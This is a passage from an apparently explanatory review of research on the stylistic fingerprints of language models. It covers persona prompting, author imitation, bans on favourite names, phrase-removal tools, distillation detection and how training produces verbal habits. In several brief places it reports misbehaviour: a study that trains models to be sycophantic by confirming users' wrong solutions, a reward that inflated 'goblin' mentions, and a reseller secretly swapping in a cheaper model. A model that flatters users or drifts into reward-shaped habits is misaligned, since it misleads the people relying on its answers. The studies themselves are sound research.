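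| Model | Separability, label | Separability, style | Adherence, label | Adherence, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.449 | 0.636 | 0.153 | 0.573 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.651 | 0.315 | 0.604 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.565 | 0.670 | 0.236 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.417 | 0.414 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.403 | 0.426 | −0.089 | −0.065 |

The GPT and Claude personas were hard to tell apart with labels but became moderately separable with style prompts. The features that changed most were those an assistant normally avoids, such as capital letters and acronyms like "lol". Politeness, which the assistant already shows, barely changed. GPT-5-mini could evidently write "lol", but the label didn't prompt it to.

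The design may explain the scores below 0.5. For each agent, every persona went through the same five scenarios once, so two conversations by the same persona never share a scenario, while one in five pairs by different personas does. If only the scenario affected similarity, a different-persona pair that shared a scenario would always be more alike than a same-persona pair, and any other different-persona pair would be more alike half the time. The score would then be 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is about what Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma scored. The true chance level is therefore probably closer to 0.4 than to 0.5, so the labels may have had a small effect on GPT-5-mini after all.

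Konnelly and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini without the rules against the assistant voice. Separability rose from 0.453 with labels to 0.518 with the style settings alone, and to 0.652 when the rules were added. The settings alone produced about 70% of the gain in adherence but only a third of the gain in separability. A model can thus adjust the listed features and still sound much the same in other respects, unless it is also prompted to drop its default voice.

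Neither prompt had much effect on the Google models, which the researchers take as a sign that responsiveness depends on the model family. A fault in how the test software passed the persona to those models could produce much the same result. The study is also a pilot, with five conversations per persona for each agent. The models often expressed a feature mechanically, for example by repeating "Thank you so much!" or starting sentences with "um". Such formulas could help to identify the source model, but the study doesn't test this because it compares one model's personas with each other. Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation showed that personas can be recognisable even when the model behind them is too.

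### Imitating real people

A model's imitation of a real person, unlike its imitation of an invented customer, can be compared with the person's own words. In *Exploring the Limits of Prompting LLMs with Speaker-Specific Rhetorical Fingerprints* (2025), Siskou and Hautli-Janisz asked models to write the decisions that commissioners deliver at the end of parole hearings. They extracted each commissioner's rhetorical habits from verbatim transcripts, added them to the prompt, and compared the results with those from a vaguer prompt. The detailed prompt brought some features closer to the commissioner's, but the models could not reproduce the whole profile. The researchers conclude that the models' "own fingerprint dominates".

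Samples of a person's writing contain habits that a description would miss. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested six models on 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. They had GPT-4.1 summarise one of an author's texts, then gave each model the summary and five other texts by that author and asked it to write the text in the author's style. They then compared the imitation with the original using an authorship verifier, which decides whether two texts have the same author. The table shows the percentage of imitations the verifier accepted. The ranges cover six models when given samples and four when not.

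| Kind of text | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94 | 95–97 |
| Email | 85–86 | 96–97 |
| Reddit | 49–57 | 50–66 |
| Blogs | 8–10 | 17–21 |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, because the verifier accepted at least 93% of the articles even when the model had seen nothing by the author. The imitation and the original had the same content, and news articles have much the same form whoever writes them. The gain from giving the model samples of the author's writing is a better measure of imitation, and it was only two to four points for news but about eleven for email.

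In a separate test, a classifier had to pick the author from a list. The right author was among its top five choices for 29% of GPT-4o's email imitations without the samples and 60% with them, compared with 80% of real emails. For blogs, the figures were 17% and 39%, compared with 96% of real posts. The samples moved the models towards the author's style, but a large gap remained for blogs.

When Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten, the results hardly changed, so the models apparently made little use of the additional evidence. Five samples may be too short to show how often an author uses a given word, but this is probably not the main obstacle, since more samples should then have helped.

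Two older Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, were among the better imitators in this study. A general inability to change style is therefore unlikely to explain the flat scores of Google's models in *Back in Style*.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, applied methods from forensic linguistics. They gave GPT-4o writing samples from a target author and had it rewrite someone else's text in that author's style. The samples were emails, text messages or tweets. The four kinds of prompt ranged from a single sentence to a procedure with planning and voting. Six verification methods estimated a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the evidence if the target wrote the text by its probability if someone else did.

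Most of the results favoured a different author. One method, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive scores near zero on a logarithmic scale. No kind of prompt was consistently better than the others, so the elaborate procedures had no clear advantage over the single sentence. Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. For emails, a method called LUAR rejected the imitations at a rate 69% higher than its rate for human texts.

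Zeng and Nini partly attribute this to vocabulary. GPT-4o's imitations had a higher type–token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) than texts of the same length by the people it imitated. People reused their favourite words and phrases more than GPT-4o did. A verifier that has learned the patterns of human writing may therefore reject an imitation for being too varied, regardless of whose style it imitates.

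Both studies used emails from the energy company Enron, but the verifiers accepted about 96% of the imitations in Wang and colleagues' study and rejected most of them in Zeng and Nini's. The difference is probably due to content. Wang and colleagues compared each imitation with an email that made the same points, so their verifiers could use topic as well as style. Zeng and Nini started from one email by an unrelated author, so the content didn't help their verifiers, and for three of the methods they also masked the words that carry most of the topic. Their results are therefore better evidence about style.

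A rejected imitation still doesn't prove that the text carries the model's own fingerprint. GPT-4o may have kept some wording from the text it was rewriting, in which case the imitation was rejected partly for the style of whoever wrote that text. A direct test would have several models imitate the same author and train a classifier to identify which model wrote each imitation. The individual-author studies also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

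### Forbidding favourite names

Instead of asking for a whole new style, a user can forbid a single habit. Character names are a convenient case, since they are easy to count and to replace. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. Their measure of repetition is the probability that two randomly chosen characters have the same name:

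SR = Σ c(c − 1) ÷ (N(N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name, N is the number of named characters, and the sum runs over all names. If five of ten characters are called Elara and the other five have unique names, SR is (5 × 4) ÷ (10 × 9), or 22%.

When the prompt didn't specify names, SR averaged about 7%. The researchers then told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names, which they listed in the prompt. The table shows the effect on Gemma 3 27B by counting how many characters had each name in about 200 stories.

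| Prompt | Most frequent names | SR |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Tiber (68), Elara (42), Elias (20) | 9.1% |
| Top 20 names forbidden | Hemlock (44), Fitzwilliam (36), Zephyr (24) | 3.0% |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. The ban still reduced repetition overall. Averaged over 19 models, the share of characters with the most frequent name fell from 21% to 8%, and SR fell by more than three-quarters. Most of the remaining repetition involved names that had been rare before the ban.

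A model keeps repeating names after its favourites are banned because the ban doesn't make its choice among the remaining names any more even. Suppose a model gives its favourite name a probability of one half, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. If software deletes the top 20 names and rescales the rest to add up to 1, the twenty-first name now has a probability of one half, and SR is unchanged. Real probabilities presumably level off further down the list, which would explain why the ban reduced repetition as much as it did.

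A ban in the prompt also changes the context, so the network computes new probabilities instead of rescaling the old ones. A list of forbidden names seems to push models towards unusual ones. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in an official American register fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B seldom named its characters until it received a list, and then called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

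Writing each story in a new conversation adds to the problem, because the model has no record of the names it used before. The name Elara may suit any one of the stories well, and only someone who reads many of them will see the repetition. Asking for less clichéd names did not reduce SR.

A different procedure worked much better without any change to the weights. The model wrote the story with placeholders, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each, and software drew one set at random according to those probabilities. This cut SR by 89% on average, so the same networks can produce a wide range of names when asked for several options. It didn't remove every favourite, as Elara kept a share of 9% to 12% throughout in one Qwen model's stories.

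When software also counted the names and rejected the overused ones, the total reduction reached 95%. Part of that reduction comes from comparing full names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's most frequent names under this method were Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which count as three different names. If only first names count, the average SR is 1.0% instead of 0.4%.

When a model's usual names are forbidden, the new names it favours may identify it just as well. Ministral 3 14B switched to Veyra, Qwen 3.6 35B to Zog, and Gemma to Hemlock. Other replacements, such as Zephyr, appeared in the output of several families and would be less useful for identifying the source.

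### Removing phrases by software and by training

Paech and colleagues built two tools to remove the over-used phrases listed in their profiles. One is a sampler that works while a model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again from the reasonably likely alternatives. At full strength it removed every listed phrase from Gemma 3 12B's stories, and GPT-5 rated the resulting prose slightly higher than the original. Acceptable alternatives must already have been among the model's likely tokens, so it didn't need the listed phrases to write acceptable prose.

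The sampler is slow, because it may have to go back hundreds of times in one text. The second tool, final token preference optimization, trains the network to avoid the phrases by itself. Each training example stops just before a forbidden phrase would begin, such as a story that has reached "Once upon a time, Princess". It marks one next token as rejected ("Elara") and several as acceptable ("Nadia", "Freya"). For each acceptable token, training reduces the quantity

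w × log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

where Δ is the acceptable token's score minus the rejected token's. These scores, called logits, are what the network turns into probabilities, and a lead of 2 makes a token about 7.4 times as probable as its rival. The margin m is 2 by default. The weight w shrinks as Δ approaches m and reaches zero there, so training stops pushing once the acceptable token leads by enough. Further terms penalise changes to the scores of all other tokens.

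Training Gemma 3 12B against lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns reduced how often those patterns appeared by 92%, 90% and 83%, respectively. With lists of 1,000 patterns, the reduction was 89% for a Mistral model and 66% for Llama 3.3 70B. For Llama, Paech and colleagues trained only the output layer, because broader training made its writing repetitive. Of the models they tested, the trained Gemma had the profile of over-used words closest to those of human authors.

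These percentages apply only to the patterns on the lists, which are a small part of the fingerprint. The lists contain almost no function words, although these give a classifier a little evidence in nearly every sentence. The training is also designed to preserve everything else. In one experiment, it lowered the scores of rejected tokens by 3.93 on average and raised those of acceptable ones by 1.23, while scores for the rest of the vocabulary moved by only 0.26. A classifier might well still recognise the trained Gemma, but Paech and colleagues left the effect on detecting machine-written text to future work.

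Training doesn't prevent new favourites either. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained in this way. Its SR was 4.4%, about half that of the ordinary version, but Tiber was still its most frequent name. When the prompt forbade its 20 most frequent names as well, it called 51 characters Fitzwilliam.

Fine-tuning on one author's work would be a much broader intervention, because every token of the author's text becomes a training example, including common words like "of" and "but" as well as striking phrases. The lightly adapted versions of Qwen in Ko and colleagues' ATLAS suggest that small changes to the weights can have a large effect. But Ko and colleagues trained them on thousands of texts and used them only to score writing, not to generate it.

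Most people have far less text to offer. Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning for this reason and because a separate model for every user would be expensive. Zeng and Nini also left it out, so neither study shows how much fine-tuning could achieve. Researchers could measure how much of the original fingerprint it removes by fine-tuning several models on the same author and testing whether a classifier can still tell them apart. They would need to use new texts on new subjects, because a model that had memorised the author's sentences could pass for the author without having learned the style.

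### Defaults, limits of prompting and limits of the network

A default is a pattern in p(text | context; weights) that appears in ordinary contexts and disappears in others. Many of the habits in these studies are defaults. GPT-5-mini left out "lol" until prompted to use it, and Gemma could name characters without using the names Tiber or Elara. Even the tendency to favor a few names is largely a default, because a different procedure removed most of it without changing the weights.

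A pattern in a model's writing counts as a limit of prompting if it persists in every context researchers have tried, even when they ask for something else. The clearest example is the failure to reproduce an individual author's rhythm and repetition. GPT-4o was given writing samples and, in some conditions, detailed instructions, but its imitations still weren't close enough to the target authors to pass most verifiers. Another prompt might succeed, since nobody can test every context. Repeated failures therefore make it more likely that the model can't do it, but they don't prove it.

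A limit of the network would persist in every context until the weights were changed. Glitch tokens, which a model may be unable to repeat even on request, come closest. None of the stylistic habits discussed here has been shown to be such a limit, and removing a habit through training wouldn't show that it was one. Antislop changes the weights, so it shows that a slightly different network can avoid the phrases, but the sampler had already shown that the original network could avoid them too.

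## How does training produce a fingerprint?

Antislop shows that a little extra training can remove a habit. Training also creates these habits, usually without the developer intending it. Pre-training leaves some in the base model, and post-training adds more conspicuous ones. A model trained on another model's text can also pick up that model's habits.

### Differences between base models

A classifier can often recognise a base model, even though base models have no single writing style. Sun and colleagues had the base versions of their four small open models continue web text and the post-trained versions answer chat prompts. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent for each pair of models, where chance is 50%, and for all four together, where chance is 25%.

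| Models | Base versions | Post-trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| Llama and Qwen | 81.7 | 97.8 |
| Llama and Mistral | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| Gemma and Mistral | 98.4 | 99.9 |
| Qwen and Mistral | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| All four | 87.3 | 96.3 |

Of the six pairs of models, all but Llama and Qwen were easy to tell apart before any post-training. If the four-way classifier confuses these two as often as the two-way classifier does, they account for about 9 of its 12.7 percentage points of error on base models, but only about 1 of its 3.7 points on post-trained models. Most of the overall improvement would then come from this pair. The base and post-trained versions also wrote different kinds of text, which may explain part of the improvement.

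Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of these differences. They had six public base models continue web pages from the first 50 characters. A neural classifier trained on a million texts per model identified the source with 85.0% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. Some of the clues seem to come from each developer's training data. Pythia often wrote the label "Category", which web pages print below an article, and Mistral used the "##" that marks a heading. Sarashina2 wrote "XXXX", a common way of masking phone numbers and email addresses.

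Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In each experiment they compared three models that differed in one respect, so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion weights) | 55.6 |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) | 49.4 |
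| Random seed (starting weights and order of the data) | 46.1 |
| Weight decay (how strongly training pulls weights towards zero) | 43.0 |
| Starting weights alone | 39.9 |

Models with the same training data can therefore still differ in style, but only slightly. The classifier did much better on the six public models, although it had twice as many candidates to choose from. The accidental differences also shrink with more training. When Suzuki and colleagues trained models on up to a trillion tokens, those that differed only in starting weights or data order became harder to tell apart.

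The starting weights may leave a more durable trace inside the network. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a network gives some tokens higher probability than others before any training, and that traces of these biases remain detectable at any later point. Detecting them involves feeding random vectors into the network and examining its internal activity, so it can't be done from text alone.

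### What post-training adds

In pre-training, developers all train their models toward much the same target, human-written text, and their datasets overlap. In post-training, each developer uses its own example dialogues and rewards, so the targets differ more, and each is much narrower than the range of text on the web.

Post-training changes which features identify a model. Sun and colleagues found that the terms that best distinguished the base models were mostly common words such as "the", "to" and "you", and that the base models tended to begin with the same few words. After post-training, openings and set phrases differed between models, and formatting became a strong clue, though it had been of little use for identifying the base models. Post-training also makes a model distinguishable from its base version. A classifier could tell the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from the post-trained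 one with 96.8% accuracy, about as well as it could tell Qwen from Mistral.

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into a habit. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more probable. Suppose one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, and the scoring program, for whatever reason, rates such answers slightly higher. If each round of training raises the odds of such an answer by 10%, then after 50 rounds the odds are about 117 times as high (1.1⁵⁰), and roughly one answer in ten mentions a goblin.

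### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" several times asked for both to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%.

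The words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where they came from. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt describing a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension with humour. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

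(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

An average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as an average response without that personality. The prompt may not account for the whole difference. People who choose a nerdy personality may also ask about fantasy games more often, and a single response that mentions goblins repeatedly counts several times.

OpenAI next examined its reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward intended to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the difference.

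This explained the mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but they were also increasing without the prompt, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

OpenAI also proposed a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The next round of training then teaches the tic directly. The table separates what OpenAI measured from what it inferred.

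| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins were far more common under Nerdy | Measured | Counts from ChatGPT responses |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Measured | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets |
| Goblins also spread without the Nerdy prompt | Measured | Mention rates during training |
| The Nerdy reward caused that spread | Inferred | The two rates rose together |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained creature words | Measured | A search of the data |
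| Those examples came from rewarded Nerdy answers | Inferred | No tracing published |
| Reusing them strengthened the habit | Inferred | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 |

Two rates can rise together because one drives the other or because something else drives both, such as a second reward for whimsy. Retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

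OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit clearly didn't depend on the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the reward may have affected the new model directly. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much the reused examples contributed.

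OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company suppressed the habit with a prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model in Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

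### A shared rise at different levels

How often the model mentioned goblins depended heavily on the persona, but the relative growth in mentions hardly did. Suppose the model at first mentioned goblins 78 times per 100,000 Nerdy responses and once per 100,000 other responses, and training tripled both rates, to 234 and 3. The Nerdy rate would still be 78 times the other, but each would be three times its level before training. Such a habit can help identify the source model even though its frequency varies so much between personas, provided the texts are long enough for the word to appear.

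Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, imitated the case with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. They trained each model to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested it under others. They repeated this with 15 different training prompts.

How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% on average under the others. For Llama, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. After training under a playful-mentor prompt that resembled Nerdy, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under other prompts, so the habit mostly did not spread.

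That seems to contradict OpenAI's account because the two use different measures. Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from the other, while OpenAI compares relative growth. In the invented example, both rates triple, so the gap between them also grows, from 77 to 231 mentions per 100,000 responses. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, such a habit has mostly stayed with the Nerdy prompt.

Earlier training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it under other prompts to be sycophantic, which here meant confirming a user's wrong solution to a problem. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the rest was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 for a model without the goblin training. Training in the default voice can therefore make later training spread further, even when it teaches a different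 behaviour. ChatGPT's models have had much training of this kind, which may be one reason a reward for one personality affected every personality.

Whether a habit appears in every persona depends partly on how the developer sets up the training. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the model's answers when it had no system prompt. With the penalty, Qwen mentioned goblins in 61.0% of its answers under the "helpful assistant" prompt used in training. Under other prompts the rate was 4.5%, down from 39.4% without the penalty.

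### Learning another model's style

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This practice is common. Sun and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much of the teacher's style passes to the student.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT-generated dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned one copy of the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on answers by the post-trained Llama and another copy on answers by the post-trained Gemma, with prompts from the same collection. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart with 98.9% accuracy. In both experiments, the fine-tuning data influenced style much more than the base model did.

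This is what the arithmetic of fine-tuning would lead one to expect. On the teacher's text, training reduces the student's average loss per token:

average of −log p(token) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Here q stands for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's. H(q) measures how unpredictable the teacher's text is, which the student can't change. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which the teacher's log-probability for a token exceeds the student's. A likelihood-based classifier adds up exactly this quantity. In the earlier example with models A and B, it was 0.02 nats a word, which made 200 words favour the true source by 55 to 1. If fine-tuning reduces it to 0.002, the same 200 words favour the teacher over the student by only about 1.5 to 1. The reduction covers every token, including "of" and "but", so a student can learn habits that nobody has noticed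 in the teacher. (Students can also pick up preferences from text that shows no visible trace of them, an effect known as subliminal learning.)

Some of the base model's influence remains, since 59.8% is above chance. Suzuki and colleagues also found some remaining influence when they fine-tuned three models with different pre-trained weights on the same examples in the same order. Their classifier identified the right model 40.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

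### Identifying a student's teacher

The second experiment shows that the two students differ, but not that each resembles its own teacher. Ko and colleagues tested this directly by applying the three-family version of ATLAS to six public models whose descriptions name GPT, Claude or Gemini as the teacher. For each text and each family k, they computed

z_k = (s_k − s₀ − μ_k) ÷ σ_k

where s_k is the average log-probability per token under ATLAS's imitation of family k, and s₀ is the average under the original Qwen model. The mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the difference come from texts by Mistral and Llama, so z_k measures how much better the imitation fits this text than it fits text by unrelated families. ATLAS attributes the text to the family with the highest z_k.

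| Student's base model | Stated teacher | Texts attributed to the teacher's family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3 |

The correct family ranked first for all six students, which would happen by chance once in 729 tries. Two of the students were built on Qwen3-8B but matched different families, so the base model can't explain the result. The test was favourable, though, because the right teacher was always among the three candidates, and for at least four of the students, ATLAS had trained on texts from that exact version of the teacher.

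### Why resemblance doesn't prove distillation

Ko and colleagues then applied ATLAS to recent models from companies that haven't named any teacher. The table shows the percentage of each model's texts that ATLAS attributed to each family.

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 |
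| GLM-5.2 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 |

Some of these percentages are as high as those of the known students. The resemblance to Claude is also unlikely to be a quirk of ATLAS, because the frontier models that Desai and colleagues tested also mistook texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for Claude's. The developers may have trained their models on Claude's or GPT's outputs, but Ko and colleagues don't assume this, and a resemblance could arise in several other ways.

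ATLAS can only pick the closest of its three candidates, and a resemblance between two models doesn't show which one learned from the other. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of their classifier's candidates, which also included Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model trained on a lot of machine-written text. When they left out ChatGPT, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. The version of ChatGPT they used, GPT-4o, came out before Phi-4, so it can't have learned from Phi-4.

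Two models may also have learned from the same text without either having learned from the other. Any developer can use UltraChat, the collection of ChatGPT dialogues that made Llama and Gemma so similar. People also post chatbot answers on the web, where they end up in other companies' pre-training data. A company's model could therefore come to resemble GPT even if the company never requested an answer from OpenAI. Similar rewards might also make models alike, if the people or programs that rate answers for different companies prefer the same style.

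Model updates make it even harder to infer distillation from ATLAS's attributions. ATLAS often confused later Gemini models with Claude, more likely because Gemini's style had moved away from the version ATLAS learned than because Google had distilled Anthropic's models. Results for the models in the table also changed between releases. ATLAS attributed 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo to Claude, but only 43.6% of those by MiniMax-M3. The developer may have changed its training data, or an unrelated change in post-training may have shifted ATLAS's choice between two similar candidates.

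The strength of this evidence depends on how often models resemble another family this closely without distillation. If 90% of distilled models and 5% of other recent models did, the resemblance would multiply the odds of distillation by 18. If 30% of other recent models did, it would only triple them. Ko and colleagues tested only two models with no reported distillation from the three families, Granite 3.0 8B and Falcon3 7B. ATLAS rejected 68.2% of Falcon3's texts, almost as many as for Granite, but at most 0.4% for each model in the table. However, both are small models from 2024, and the web now contains much more chatbot text. A better estimate would require testing recent models whose developers can document that they used no other company's outputs.

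## Is the fingerprint a property of the network or of its default character?

A fingerprint comes from training, but once training is over it could be a property of the weights, the deployed system (the weights plus the sampling software and any hidden instructions), the default assistant character, or the training lineage. Each possibility predicts different conditions under which the fingerprint should change.

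| Owner | The fingerprint should survive | The fingerprint should change with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new persona, prompt or sampling method | Further training |
| Deployed system | A new persona on the same service | New settings or hidden instructions, even with the same weights |
| Default assistant | Roles that resemble the assistant | Text that moves away from the assistant |
| Training lineage | An updated version of the model | A different line of training |

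A fingerprint consists of many habits, and they don't all need to have the same owner.

### Sampling and hidden instructions

The best-known setting of the sampling software is the temperature T, which replaces each probability p with a number proportional to p^(1/T). If a network gives "but" twice the probability of "however", the ratio becomes 4 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 1.4 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Changing the temperature can therefore strengthen or weaken the network's preference for one token over another, but can't reverse it.

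Sun and colleagues' classifier could hardly distinguish between answers that Llama 3.1 8B produced under different sampling methods. Its best result was 59.6%, for distinguishing answers made by always choosing the most likely token from answers made by drawing tokens at random. For pairs of random methods, its accuracy was between 50.0% and 52.1%, about the same as guessing. In choosing among five temperatures from 0 to 1, it was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Temperature therefore has a detectable effect, but it is small compared with the differences between models.

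Word overlap gives a similar result. Two answers to the same prompt shared more words when one chat model wrote both (an average score of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when two different models did (0.50).

Sampling therefore explains little of the fingerprint, though more random drawing can obscure it, as it did in Ko and colleagues' tests.

Hidden instructions can do more, because they change the context and therefore the model's probabilities. If OpenAI deleted the ban on mentioning goblins from GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, the weights would stay the same, but the model would presumably mention goblins again. Freeburg's instruction to avoid markdown removed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's dashes. How often such a feature appears depends on the deployed system, so an observer who doesn't know the instructions can't attribute its frequency to the weights alone.

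### Style borrowed from the conversation

The context also includes the earlier conversation, and a model can pick up another model's style from it. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) studied what would happen if a reseller let Claude Sonnet 5.5 answer the first four turns and then secretly switched to a cheaper model. A classifier judged whether Sonnet wrote the next reply, with a threshold meant to reject one in twenty of Sonnet's own replies.

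DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed this test 97% of the time in its own conversations, but only 72% of the time when it continued Sonnet's. The failure rate of Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, fell from 87% to 54%. The effect was weaker when GPT-6.1 Sol had begun the conversation, with DeepSeek's failure rate falling only from 98% to 92%.

The cause was imitation of style. Much of the effect disappeared when Tian had another model restate the earlier replies in its own words. When a model rewrote them in the style of a third model, the new replies became more like that third model's instead.

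When a model continued another model's conversation, the classifier's log-odds for the other model rose by 6.52 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 680. If the odds started at one to a million, they would still end at only about one to 1,500. A model can therefore move a long way towards another's fingerprint and still be recognisable as itself.

Tian concludes that a fingerprint is a property of a model and its history. The history is part of the context in p(text | context; weights), so a claim about a network-level style has to specify whose earlier replies the context may contain. Most attribution studies use the first answer of a conversation, where there is no earlier reply to imitate, so imitation can't explain the fingerprint there. In a long conversation, though, some of a model's consistency may come from imitating its own earlier replies.

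Long conversations also changed models' answers to trivial questions. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B answered "3" 94% of the time in new conversations, but after a long conversation it answered "7" 77% of the time. One-word answers like those Bruckner collected therefore depend on the conversation as well as the weights, even when the model isn't given a new persona.

### Role-play as the assistant in costume

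A persona may be only the default assistant playing a role. If so, the fingerprint that survives role-play would belong to the assistant, and the personas in the experiments would all have kept the assistant's style.

Lu and colleagues found clear cases of a model keeping its default character when assigned a role that resembles the assistant. When a system prompt told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and a user asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant character, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it wrote, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. The patent specialist in Ko and colleagues' benchmark is probably also close to the assistant, so the high accuracy under that persona may partly reflect the assistant's style.

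In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 3 4B for parts of the assistant that stay active during role-play. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them tied to a recognisable concept or behaviour. They compared the default assistant, four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and stories the model wrote on request. To find out what a feature does, they strengthened or suppressed it and examined how the text changed.

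A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of the texts under every persona, including the dog, but in at most 2.2% of the stories. At the three network depths the researchers examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the personas, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona retains a core of the assistant, while a story character does not. They found similar results in Llama 3.1 8B.

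The prompts may explain part of this contrast. The personas were replying to users who expressed anger, stress and other emotions, while the users in the story prompts only wanted a story and didn't need comforting. However, strengthening most of these features changed how the personas behaved but not how the story characters did, which the difference in prompts doesn't easily explain.

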